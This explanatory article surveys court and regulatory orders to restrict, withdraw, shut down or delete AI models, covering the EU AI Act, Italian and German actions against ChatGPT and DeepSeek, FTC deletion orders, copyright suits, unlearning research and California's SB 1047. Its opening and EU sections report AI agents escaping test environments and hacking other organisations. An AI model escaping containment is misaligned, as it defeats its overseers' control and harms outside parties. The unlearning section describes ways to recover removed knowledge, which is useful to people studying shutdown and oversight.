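# Court and government orders to shut down or delete AI models

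## What it means to block, withdraw, shut down or delete a model

Courts and public officials can order a company to limit, withdraw, switch off or destroy an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most such orders have come from privacy or consumer cases, in which a regulator objected to how a company had gathered or handled people's data. In 2026 danger became a ground for orders too. That summer AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, escaped from test environments at the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The US government had already issued an order on Anthropic's models in June. In September a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (AFP,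 quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is less clear what a recall would do to software than to a faulty car.

### Weights, copies and servers

A trained model is a set of files containing numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and a program combines them with a user's input to compute the output. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it, because the weights must be held in the memory of a server with several high-end processors. Most people therefore use models of this size through a website, app or programming interface that sends their request to someone else's data centre.

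Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that keeps its weights private may have many copies, in backups and in its cloud partners' data centres, but it knows roughly where they are. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that others can download, run and alter the model, and nobody has a list of the downloaded copies.

Altering a model produces a derivative model, such as a version that a hospital has trained further on medical text. It is not always clear which models count as derivatives. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models made by training other companies' open-weight models on R1's answers. These contain none of R1's weights but reproduce some of its ability, so an order against "R1 and its derivatives" would have to specify whether it covers them.

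### Five kinds of order

An order can act on the use of a model, on access to it, on its supply, on the servers or on the weights.

| Order | What it stops | Whom it binds | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction of a use | One purpose, group of users or kind of data processing, while the model keeps running | The developer, or a business that uses the model | Yes, by changing settings or contracts back |
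| National block | Access to a service from one country | The service's operator, or app stores and internet providers | Yes, often within hours |
| Withdrawal or recall | Withdrawal stops further supply; recall also takes out of use what customers already have | The provider and others in the supply chain | Yes, once the provider has fixed the fault, though customers may have moved on |
| Shutdown | All running of the model on the servers that the order covers | The developer and any company hosting the model | Yes, as long as someone keeps the weights |
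| Deletion | Any future running from the destroyed copies | Whoever holds the copies that the order names | Only from another copy, or by training the model again |

A harsher order does not always do more to take a model out of use. Deletion is the harshest of the five for the company subject to it, because retraining a large model can take months and a great deal of money. But a deletion order binds only the holder it names. If the weights are already public, a deletion order against the developer takes less out of circulation than a shutdown order against a developer that holds the only copies.

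The orders also differ in how easily an authority can check compliance. Anyone online in the country where a block applies can see whether it works. To confirm a deletion, a regulator has to trust the company's word or inspect its storage, and even an inspection cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

### Two grounds and two routes

An authority may act because a company broke the law, for instance by training a model on data it had no right to use. The US Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders are based on such violations. An authority may also act because a model is dangerous, whether or not anybody has broken a rule. Documents and witnesses can help show that a company broke the law in the past, but showing that a model is dangerous largely means predicting harm from tests or from an incident that might have gone worse, and experts can disagree about the same test results.

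The order can come from a court or an official. A court normally hears both sides before it grants an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, although a judge can grant a temporary one quickly. An official's order can take effect immediately, so the company has to challenge it afterwards and bear the losses in the meantime. The reason for an order does not determine who issues it. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a court act because a model was dangerous, while European data-protection authorities act on unlawful conduct by administrative order.

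### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, takes the terms withdrawal and recall from product law, where they apply to goods such as toys and electrical appliances. Article 3 defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system that deployers already have to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

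Both definitions concern an AI *system*, the finished product such as a chatbot. The Act has no matching definition for a *model*, the component inside, although it lets the Commission seek a model's recall. The system definitions are easy to apply by analogy to a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer would cut off its customers in the EU, but it would keep the weights and could go on running the model elsewhere. The definitions are harder to apply to a model with open weights, because a customer who "returns" a file may still have a copy, and a hobbyist running the model at home is not a deployer.

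National authorities deal with systems. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product rules, must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the Act, it requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period it sets, which is at most 15 working days, or less if other EU product law has a shorter limit. If the operator does too little, the authority takes provisional measures, which can include prohibiting or restricting the system on its national market, withdrawing it or recalling it. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days for practices the Act bans outright.

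The authority can open this procedure because a system is dangerous, but it can issue the order only if the system has broken a rule. Under Article 82, it can also require the operator to remove the risk from a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. No judge has to approve any of these steps beforehand. EU market surveillance law normally gives the operator at least ten working days to comment before the authority decides, except in urgent cases, and a court may review the decision later.

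The Commission oversees general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk requires an earlier evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, roughly one that could spread across the EU. Withdrawal or recall doesn't require such an evaluation and need only be "necessary and appropriate". The article sets no deadline. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may first hold a structured dialogue in which a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

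Although Article 93 frames these measures as requests, a provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 93 does not provide for officials to switch a model off themselves, and a provider with its servers outside Europe could refuse and pay the fine.

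Both powers are new. The national procedure applies from 2 August 2026, according to Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, and so do the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left Articles 79, 93 and 101 as they were but changed the provisions around them.

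The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems tied to regulated products. According to a recital reproduced in Springlex (2024), the Article 79 procedure applies only to high-risk systems, banned systems and systems that breach transparency rules. Authorities can hardly enforce duties that do not yet apply, so for now the procedure mainly covers banned systems and transparency breaches. A new ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

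The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models. For these systems the AI Office has a market surveillance authority's powers, including withdrawal and recall, but it must notify the national authority before it uses them on that country's market. It can enforce corrective orders with daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change those payments after they are imposed. This power looks stronger than Article 93, since refusing costs more each day.

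By early December 2026 the European Commission had only asked questions. It describes technical dialogue with providers as a "first tool of choice". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, and Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to over 30 recipients. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about the summer's break-ins, after the AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

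Those proceedings may depend on whether the Act applies at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before their release, and lawyers told the press that this exempts testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking reply that the break-ins could amount to a failure of risk assessment. Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal and recall suit the case badly because both deal with supply to a market. A model that escapes during an internal test may not have reached any customer, so stopping it would require a shutdown.

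### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

The best-known halts of AI services in Europe have come from data-protection authorities, whose powers the AI Act leaves in place. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure. The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets an authority limit processing temporarily or permanently. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, gave inaccurate information about individuals, and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier a fault had exposed the titles of some users' conversations and the payment details of some subscribers.

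In the terms used above, the Garante restricted a use. OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot for Italians without processing their data, so within about a day it blocked the whole service in Italy, and the restriction became a national block. On 11 April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the restriction. OpenAI had until the end of the month to publish an explanation of its data processing, name a proper legal basis for training, and give people ways to object and to have false statements about them corrected or erased. It also had to ask users their age and, by 30 September, add a fuller age-verification system. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began. OpenAI had added an objection form and an age question, and it offered to erase inaccurate statements because it said it could not yet correct them.

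The investigation continued after the service came back. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost three years after the halt. No court had ruled on the halt while it was in force.

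The block did not change the model. OpenAI kept using the same weights, including whatever they had absorbed from Italians' data, to serve the rest of the world. Inside Italy, Microsoft's Bing search engine still offered a chat feature based on an OpenAI model. Users also found ways around the block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose. Two days is a short window, but the quick recovery is consistent with people having regained access or found a substitute.

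### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany, 2025

The Garante could bargain with OpenAI because the company wanted its Italian users back. DeepSeek was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and the Garante found the reply wholly insufficient. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. By then the app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which stopped new users from downloading it there but did not remove it from phones that already had it.

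In May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's conditions for sending users' data to China, stop sending it, or remove its apps from the German app stores. The company did none of these things, and on 27 June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms must examine such complaints promptly, but they decide for themselves whether to remove the apps.

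Neither authority's action affected the weights. DeepSeek had published R1 on 20 January, ten days before the Italian order, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it, and by 29 January Microsoft was offering R1 on its own cloud service. A firm in Milan or Berlin could download the files and run them on its own server, and neither case made this unlawful. Doing so would send no data to China, which was the transfer Kamp objected to. A privacy regulator can therefore tolerate the surviving copies, but every copy would have mattered if the complaint had been that R1 helped people to build weapons.

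## Deleting models that were built or used unlawfully

The Italian and German authorities acted against services, but not against the models themselves. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection and competition agency, has ordered companies to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the disgorgement of money, in which a wrongdoer gives up the profit from a wrong. It is also called algorithmic destruction or model deletion.

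### Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Kurbo

The FTC issued the first such order on 25 November 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled voters for political campaigns. In 2014 the company and Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer, paid US Facebook users a few dollars each to answer a survey and share their profile data. Half of them at first refused to share it, according to Commissioner Noah Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* (2019). The survey app then displayed a promise not to download names or other identifying information, but it collected users' Facebook IDs. Kogan used the answers and "likes" of about 250,000 to 270,000 users to train an algorithm to predict personality from likes alone. He could then score the personalities of their Facebook friends, who had not taken the survey but whose data the app had also collected, 50 to 65 million people in all.

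Deleting only the survey data would have left Cambridge Analytica with a working algorithm, so the FTC's *Final Order* required it to destroy both the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came even partly from the data. The company had ten days from the order's effective date, or longer for material that a government agency was holding.

The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and neither agreed to the order nor answered the complaint, so the FTC could treat its own allegations as established. In the remedy section of his opinion, Phillips describes the deletion clause in one sentence, and his only argument for extending it to algorithms is the FTC's general leeway to prevent repeat violations. Kogan and the chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled on similar terms. Phillips notes that Kogan and an affiliated company had earlier certified to Facebook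 that they had deleted the data, although other people or organisations still had it.

Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, was the first company to accept such an order for a commercial face-recognition model. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), a notice from a US privacy group, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to apply face recognition only if users switched it on, but gave users that choice only in certain places. It also allegedly kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

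The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* introduced the term "Affected Work Product", which later orders copied. It meant "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users, so it covered a model even if their photos made up only a small share of its training data. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and 90 days to delete the Affected Work Product, with a sworn statement each time. It could keep material that it needed to preserve as evidence in a lawsuit. It also had 90 days to delete its face embeddings (lists of numbers describing a face), unless the person now consented. The order made no such exception for models, so a model trained on the photos had to be deleted even if every user later agreed to its use.

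Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The law firm Weil (2021) points out that earlier FTC orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the underlying data.

A 2022 order applied the remedy to children's data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. US law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. According to the FTC's announcement, the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13, and hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13. The order required the companies to delete the data they had collected without parental consent, destroy any models or algorithms developed with unlawfully collected data, and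 pay $1.5 million. A federal court approved it on 3 March 2022, after both sides had signed it and asked the court to enter it (U.S. Department of Justice, *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order*, 2022).

Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that represents companies, warned in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that the FTC might demand the destruction of algorithms in products unrelated to the violation. If WW had used the children's records to improve a diet model for adults, the order would have covered that model too.

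In 2023 the FTC put deletion clauses into settlements with Edmodo, an education technology company accused of misusing pupils' data, and with Amazon's camera subsidiary Ring. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Ring had to delete data products, including algorithms, derived from customers' videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

### Rite Aid and harmful use

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned its use of face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. Two contractors helped the company build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities. Acting on these alerts, employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called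 the police. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, or asked its suppliers whether they had.

In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also agreed to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The settlement needed approval from a federal district court and, because Rite Aid was bankrupt, from a bankruptcy court.

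The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, uses the case to distinguish two remedies. Data-based disgorgement destroys a model because its developer obtained the training data unlawfully. Use-based disgorgement destroys a model because using it causes harm, even if its developer built it lawfully. The Rite Aid order falls between the two because it was based on harmful use, but its deletion clause applied to models according to their training data. As Lee notes, the clause may not have covered the model Rite Aid was using. If a supplier had trained the faulty model on other photographs, it could keep the model and sell it to another shop. The settlement protected Rite Aid's customers through the ban, which restricted a use and could work without destroying any weights.

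By Lee's count, the FTC had used the remedy in at least nine settlements after Cambridge Analytica. No company had contested a deletion order through to a judgment, and no party opposed the Kurbo and Rite Aid settlements when judges approved them. Courts have therefore not tested whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to destroy a valuable model, or settled how to decide how much of it must be deleted.

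### The FTC's retreat in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has since become less willing to use the remedy. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy reports that on 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 consent order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate product reviews. That order banned a service and did not concern model deletion, but the review covers every final order.

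The FTC's settlement with the dating service OkCupid on 30 March 2026 showed the change more directly. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had violated its privacy policy by giving an outside company nearly three million user photos and location data, without limits on their use. OkCupid's founders had invested in the recipient, a face-recognition company. The case resembles Everalbum's, but the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) contains no deletion clause. It forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices, and requires them to keep records and report on compliance. The companies did not admit wrongdoing.

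Clarifai, which received the photos in 2014, was not a defendant. It nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and it is not known whether derivative models survive elsewhere. The only public evidence of the deletion is the company's own statements, and no published order defines what counted as a model trained on the photos.

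Commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the settlement that deletion was among "the more extreme measures" but that all options remained open. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) adds that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data also required no deletion. The FTC still has whatever power it had in 2019 to order deletion, so a future majority could use it again.

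### Is deletion proportionate?

The main argument for deletion is that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. Weil reports that Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the Everalbum order to making a company give up the money it had earned by deceiving customers. Tiffany Li's *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022) adds a reason specific to machine learning. A model keeps what Li calls an "algorithmic shadow", the lasting imprint of its training data, so a person's data may still contribute to a company's product after the company deletes their record.

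Deletion orders also deter violations. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering money from defendants in such cases. If a company can keep its model and only has to promise to behave better, it loses little.

In *The Deletion Remedy*, Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) accepts that deletion can deter but argues that it can also be grossly disproportionate. An order in Everalbum's terms takes the whole model, however little the unlawful data contributed, whereas disgorgement of money takes only the profit that came from the wrong. Suppose that a company trained a model on ten million photos and had no right to 10,000 of them. It would lose the whole model, even though those photos make up 0.1% of the data and the model might have worked just as well without them. Wilf-Townsend wants courts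 to weigh how culpable the company was, how much each side stands to lose and whether a narrower order would be enough.

Supporters of deletion can answer that nobody knows how to divide a model's value among its training examples. They can add that companies would have little reason to check where their data came from if a small share of unlawful data never led to deletion. That is a good objection to a fixed threshold but a weaker one to Wilf-Townsend's test, because a judge could still order deletion if a company had knowingly taken the data. The cost of deletion also depends more on the model's size than on how serious the violation was. A company can retrain a small face-recognition model on lawful photos fairly cheaply, but replacing a large language model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

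Deletion can also burden innocent firms while doing little to penalize the wrongdoer, Lee argues, because many firms can contribute to one AI product. One may gather data, another may train a model, and others may adapt it or build services on it. For example, a clinic that relied on a deleted model would lose its software, while the developer kept several years' revenue. Product recalls also inconvenience blameless buyers, but those buyers usually get a repair or a refund. The Everalbum order provided neither for businesses that had bought the company's technology, and it had no clause on recalling their copies. A regulator could reduce this harm by giving customers time to switch, if the model was not hurting anyone in the meantime.

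### The European test

European data-protection authorities take a more graduated approach. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models and personal data. It lists possible responses to unlawful training, including a fine, a temporary limit on processing and the erasure of part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, an authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, depending on the facts and whether the measure is proportionate. The authority does not need a court's approval first, as with the Italian halt of ChatGPT.

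The Board also considered models that are trained unlawfully but later made anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, directly or by querying it, is insignificant. The GDPR then no longer applies to the model's operation, so the earlier violation does not make its later use unlawful, although the authority can still punish the violation. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, the same model would have to be deleted because of how it was trained. The European approach depends on whether the model still contains personal data, so it doesn't answer Slaughter's objection that the company keeps the benefit of its violation.

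### Copyright and the question of copies

Copyright owners can also ask for destruction, and their cases are more likely to produce a contested ruling. Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court that finds infringement may order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to reproduce them. Congress had articles like printing plates and film negatives in mind. A claimant could argue that a model is a copy, because it has memorised protected text, or that it is an article used to make copies, because it can reproduce that text on request. Even if the court accepts one of these arguments, it can refuse to order destruction, because the remedy is discretionary.

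*The New York Times* relied on this section in December 2023, when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft and asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its work. In April 2025 a federal judge let the main infringement claims proceed. If the court finds that the training was fair use, an exception in US law for certain unlicensed uses, the training will not justify a destruction order. If the newspaper wins, the question of whether deletion is proportionate will arise on a much larger scale than in the Everalbum case, because the newspaper's articles are a small part of the models' training data. Wilf-Townsend's *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), an early version of his argument, gave this lawsuit as an example where deletion would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law.

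In settling a lawsuit brought by authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, subject to any duty to preserve evidence. The settlement did not require it to delete any model. This is consistent with Judge William Alsup's ruling in June 2025 that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

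In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave different answers on whether a model is a copy. In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain, but it still argued that bringing the model into the country amounted to importing an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November. It held that an intangible thing such as a model could count as an "article" under the law, but that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the point.

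A week after the London ruling, the Munich Regional Court decided a lawsuit against OpenAI by GEMA, which licenses music in Germany, over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT could reproduce much of the lyrics when given simple prompts. The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose information about its use of them and pay damages. The ruling was open to appeal.

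The evidence explains part of the difference, since GEMA could show that the model reproduced the songs. In Germany, copyright owners can demand that infringers destroy unlawful copies unless this would be disproportionate. If higher courts accept the Munich reasoning, a court could order the destruction of a model that has memorised copyrighted works. OpenAI would have a strong case for removing the nine songs and keeping the rest of the model, which has learned from a large part of the internet.

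### Can a company remove the data and keep the model?

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The surest method is to retrain the model without the disputed data, which takes about as much computation as the original training. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed preparing for removals in advance. For example, a developer might split its training data into 20 equal parts, train a separate sub-model on each, and combine their answers by a vote. Each record then influences only one sub-model. To remove a record, the developer deletes it and retrains that sub-model, which takes about one twentieth of the original computation.

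The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If ten records fall at random among the 20 parts, they affect about eight parts on average (20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)), so the developer has to redo about 40% of the training. With 100 records, the average is almost 20 parts, and the developer has to redo nearly all of it. The method therefore suits an order about one person better than an order about every user of an app. Each sub-model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can make the combined system less accurate. Developers do not normally train large language models this way.

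Cheaper methods adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked it about others that could not be worked out from the first group. The model recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. Since the retraining had not supplied the answers, they must have remained in the weights.

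Later experiments also found that knowledge removed by unlearning can be recovered. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), stored the weights of unlearned models at lower precision, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run. Before this compression, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compression to four bits per weight raised the figure to 83%, without any attack on the models. Zora Che and colleagues, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training.

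More thorough removal is possible but takes more computation. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce Lee and colleagues, describes a method that first suppresses the unwanted ability, then trains a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the suppressed one. The copy learned the wanted behaviour without most of the hidden remnants of the unwanted ability. It resisted relearning that ability about as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation. A company ordered to use this method would therefore still face most of the expense of a new training run.

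How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a private model can control how it is compressed and retrained, so suppression may be enough to stop the model from repeating someone's address. Any user can compress or retrain an open-weight model, which may bring the address back. A regulator that accepts unlearning in place of deletion would therefore need to test the model before and after compression and retraining. Outsiders would also have to check a company's statement that a model has unlearned something, because that is a scientific claim, whereas Everalbum only had to swear that it had destroyed the files.

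## Asking a court to stop a dangerous model: SB 1047 and the lawsuits of 2026

The FTC's deletion orders dealt with wrongs that companies had already committed, whereas California's SB 1047 was mainly meant to prevent harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It put safety duties on the developers of the largest models and let the state's attorney general sue a developer that broke them. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists twelve versions, and the orders a judge could make changed as the bill was amended.

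### What a judge could have ordered

The bill's term for the models it applied to was "covered models." The June wording below comes from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Version | Orders against the model | Harm or risk required |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February | Deletion, as a form of injunction; full shutdown | For deletion, harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
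| Amended, 5 June | "deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model"; full shutdown | For deletion and other injunctions, death, bodily harm, harm to property, theft, or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Amended, 3 July | Modification, full shutdown or deletion of the model and of derivatives the developer controlled | Much the same list, now for all three orders |
| As passed in late August | "Injunctive or declaratory relief" | None for an injunction |

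Oddly, the June draft applied its harm requirement to injunctions and deletion but not to full shutdown, which it listed in a separate paragraph with damages. For violations before 2026, a judge could not order deletion and could order a full shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat.

The August amendments removed the list of orders, but a judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown. The final bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term meant mass casualties from certain weapons, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or other harm of comparable severity. An injunction to take such a model off the market would have enforced this prohibition.

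It is less certain that a court could have ordered deletion. The attorney general could have relied on a catch-all clause allowing any other relief the court thought appropriate. The developer would have answered that lawmakers had considered a deletion power and removed it from the bill, which California courts treat as evidence that lawmakers did not want it. The developer could also have argued that weights on a disconnected drive endanger nobody, but that argument would have been weak if it had already failed to keep thieves out of its systems.

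The August changes broadened the court's power in one respect. The bill that the California Legislature sent to the governor would have let the attorney general seek an injunction for any violation, including a failure to write a safety plan, before the model had hurt anyone. The requirement of harm or imminent risk applied only to the main civil penalty, which was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

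### The developer's own duty

A separate clause required developers to be able to stop their models themselves, whether or not anyone sued. The final bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping the operation of the model and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The developer needed this ability before training began. It also had to write its own conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure.

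The enrolled text of California's SB 1047 defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. A model made by further training a covered model also counted if that training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The smallest data centre that met the bill's definition of a computing cluster could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so it would have needed about 12 days at full theoretical speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. A state agency could have changed the computing thresholds from 2027.

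Until the summer, the bill allowed developers to claim an exemption from the duty by giving reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. A California Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, and the final bill did not include one.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Developers of open-weight models said they could not comply with a shutdown requirement, because they had no control over copies on other people's computers. If the law made them responsible for those copies, the safe course would be to stop publishing weights. In August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might later switch off.

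The early wording gave them reason to worry, because it defined a full shutdown as covering all copies and derivatives on machines held by "a person", which could mean anyone. The June draft narrowed this to the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also excluded models supplied under a standard, non-negotiated licence, as most open-weight models are. Wiener told critics that the shutdown duty did not apply to models outside the developer's control, and the final definition made that explicit.

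By the time Li's article appeared, someone who had downloaded a model had little to fear from the shutdown clause, but a business that used the model through the developer's servers could still lose access to it. Open-weight developers had a better objection to another part of the bill, which required them to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions would not cause critical harm. But that objection concerned future releases, since Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under the bill's threshold.

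The limit to copies the developer controlled was hard to avoid. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later someone posted them as a torrent, which lets users' computers pass files directly to one another. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete those already on other people's computers. Ordinary weight files contain no remote off switch, and if the program running them had to check in with the developer first, users could easily replace it. A court could order a developer and a hosting site to stop offering the files, but the injunction would bind only the parties and those who knowingly act with them.

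Cloud companies offer some control over very large models because they rent out the servers those models need. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's resources. But this requirement would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a downloaded model takes far less.

The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a shutdown order could stop an open-weight model only before its release. The bill's main protection against a dangerous open-weight model was the ban on releasing it, which depended on the developer's tests finding the danger in time. The limit also meant that the kind of release that is hardest to reverse carried the lightest shutdown duty. Extending the duty to every copy would not have solved this, because no developer could have complied.

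### Acting before anyone is hurt

Anthropic raised a different objection in a July 2024 letter. At the time, the bill let the state penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might force companies to spend money on the wrong ones. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans and to be liable if a catastrophe followed, with the quality of the plan counting for or against them.

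Wiener, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other supporters replied that a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late, because it cannot undo deaths and the damage may be greater than the company can pay. A developer that expects to go bankrupt after either a moderately bad outcome or a far worse one has less reason to spend money on preventing the worse one.

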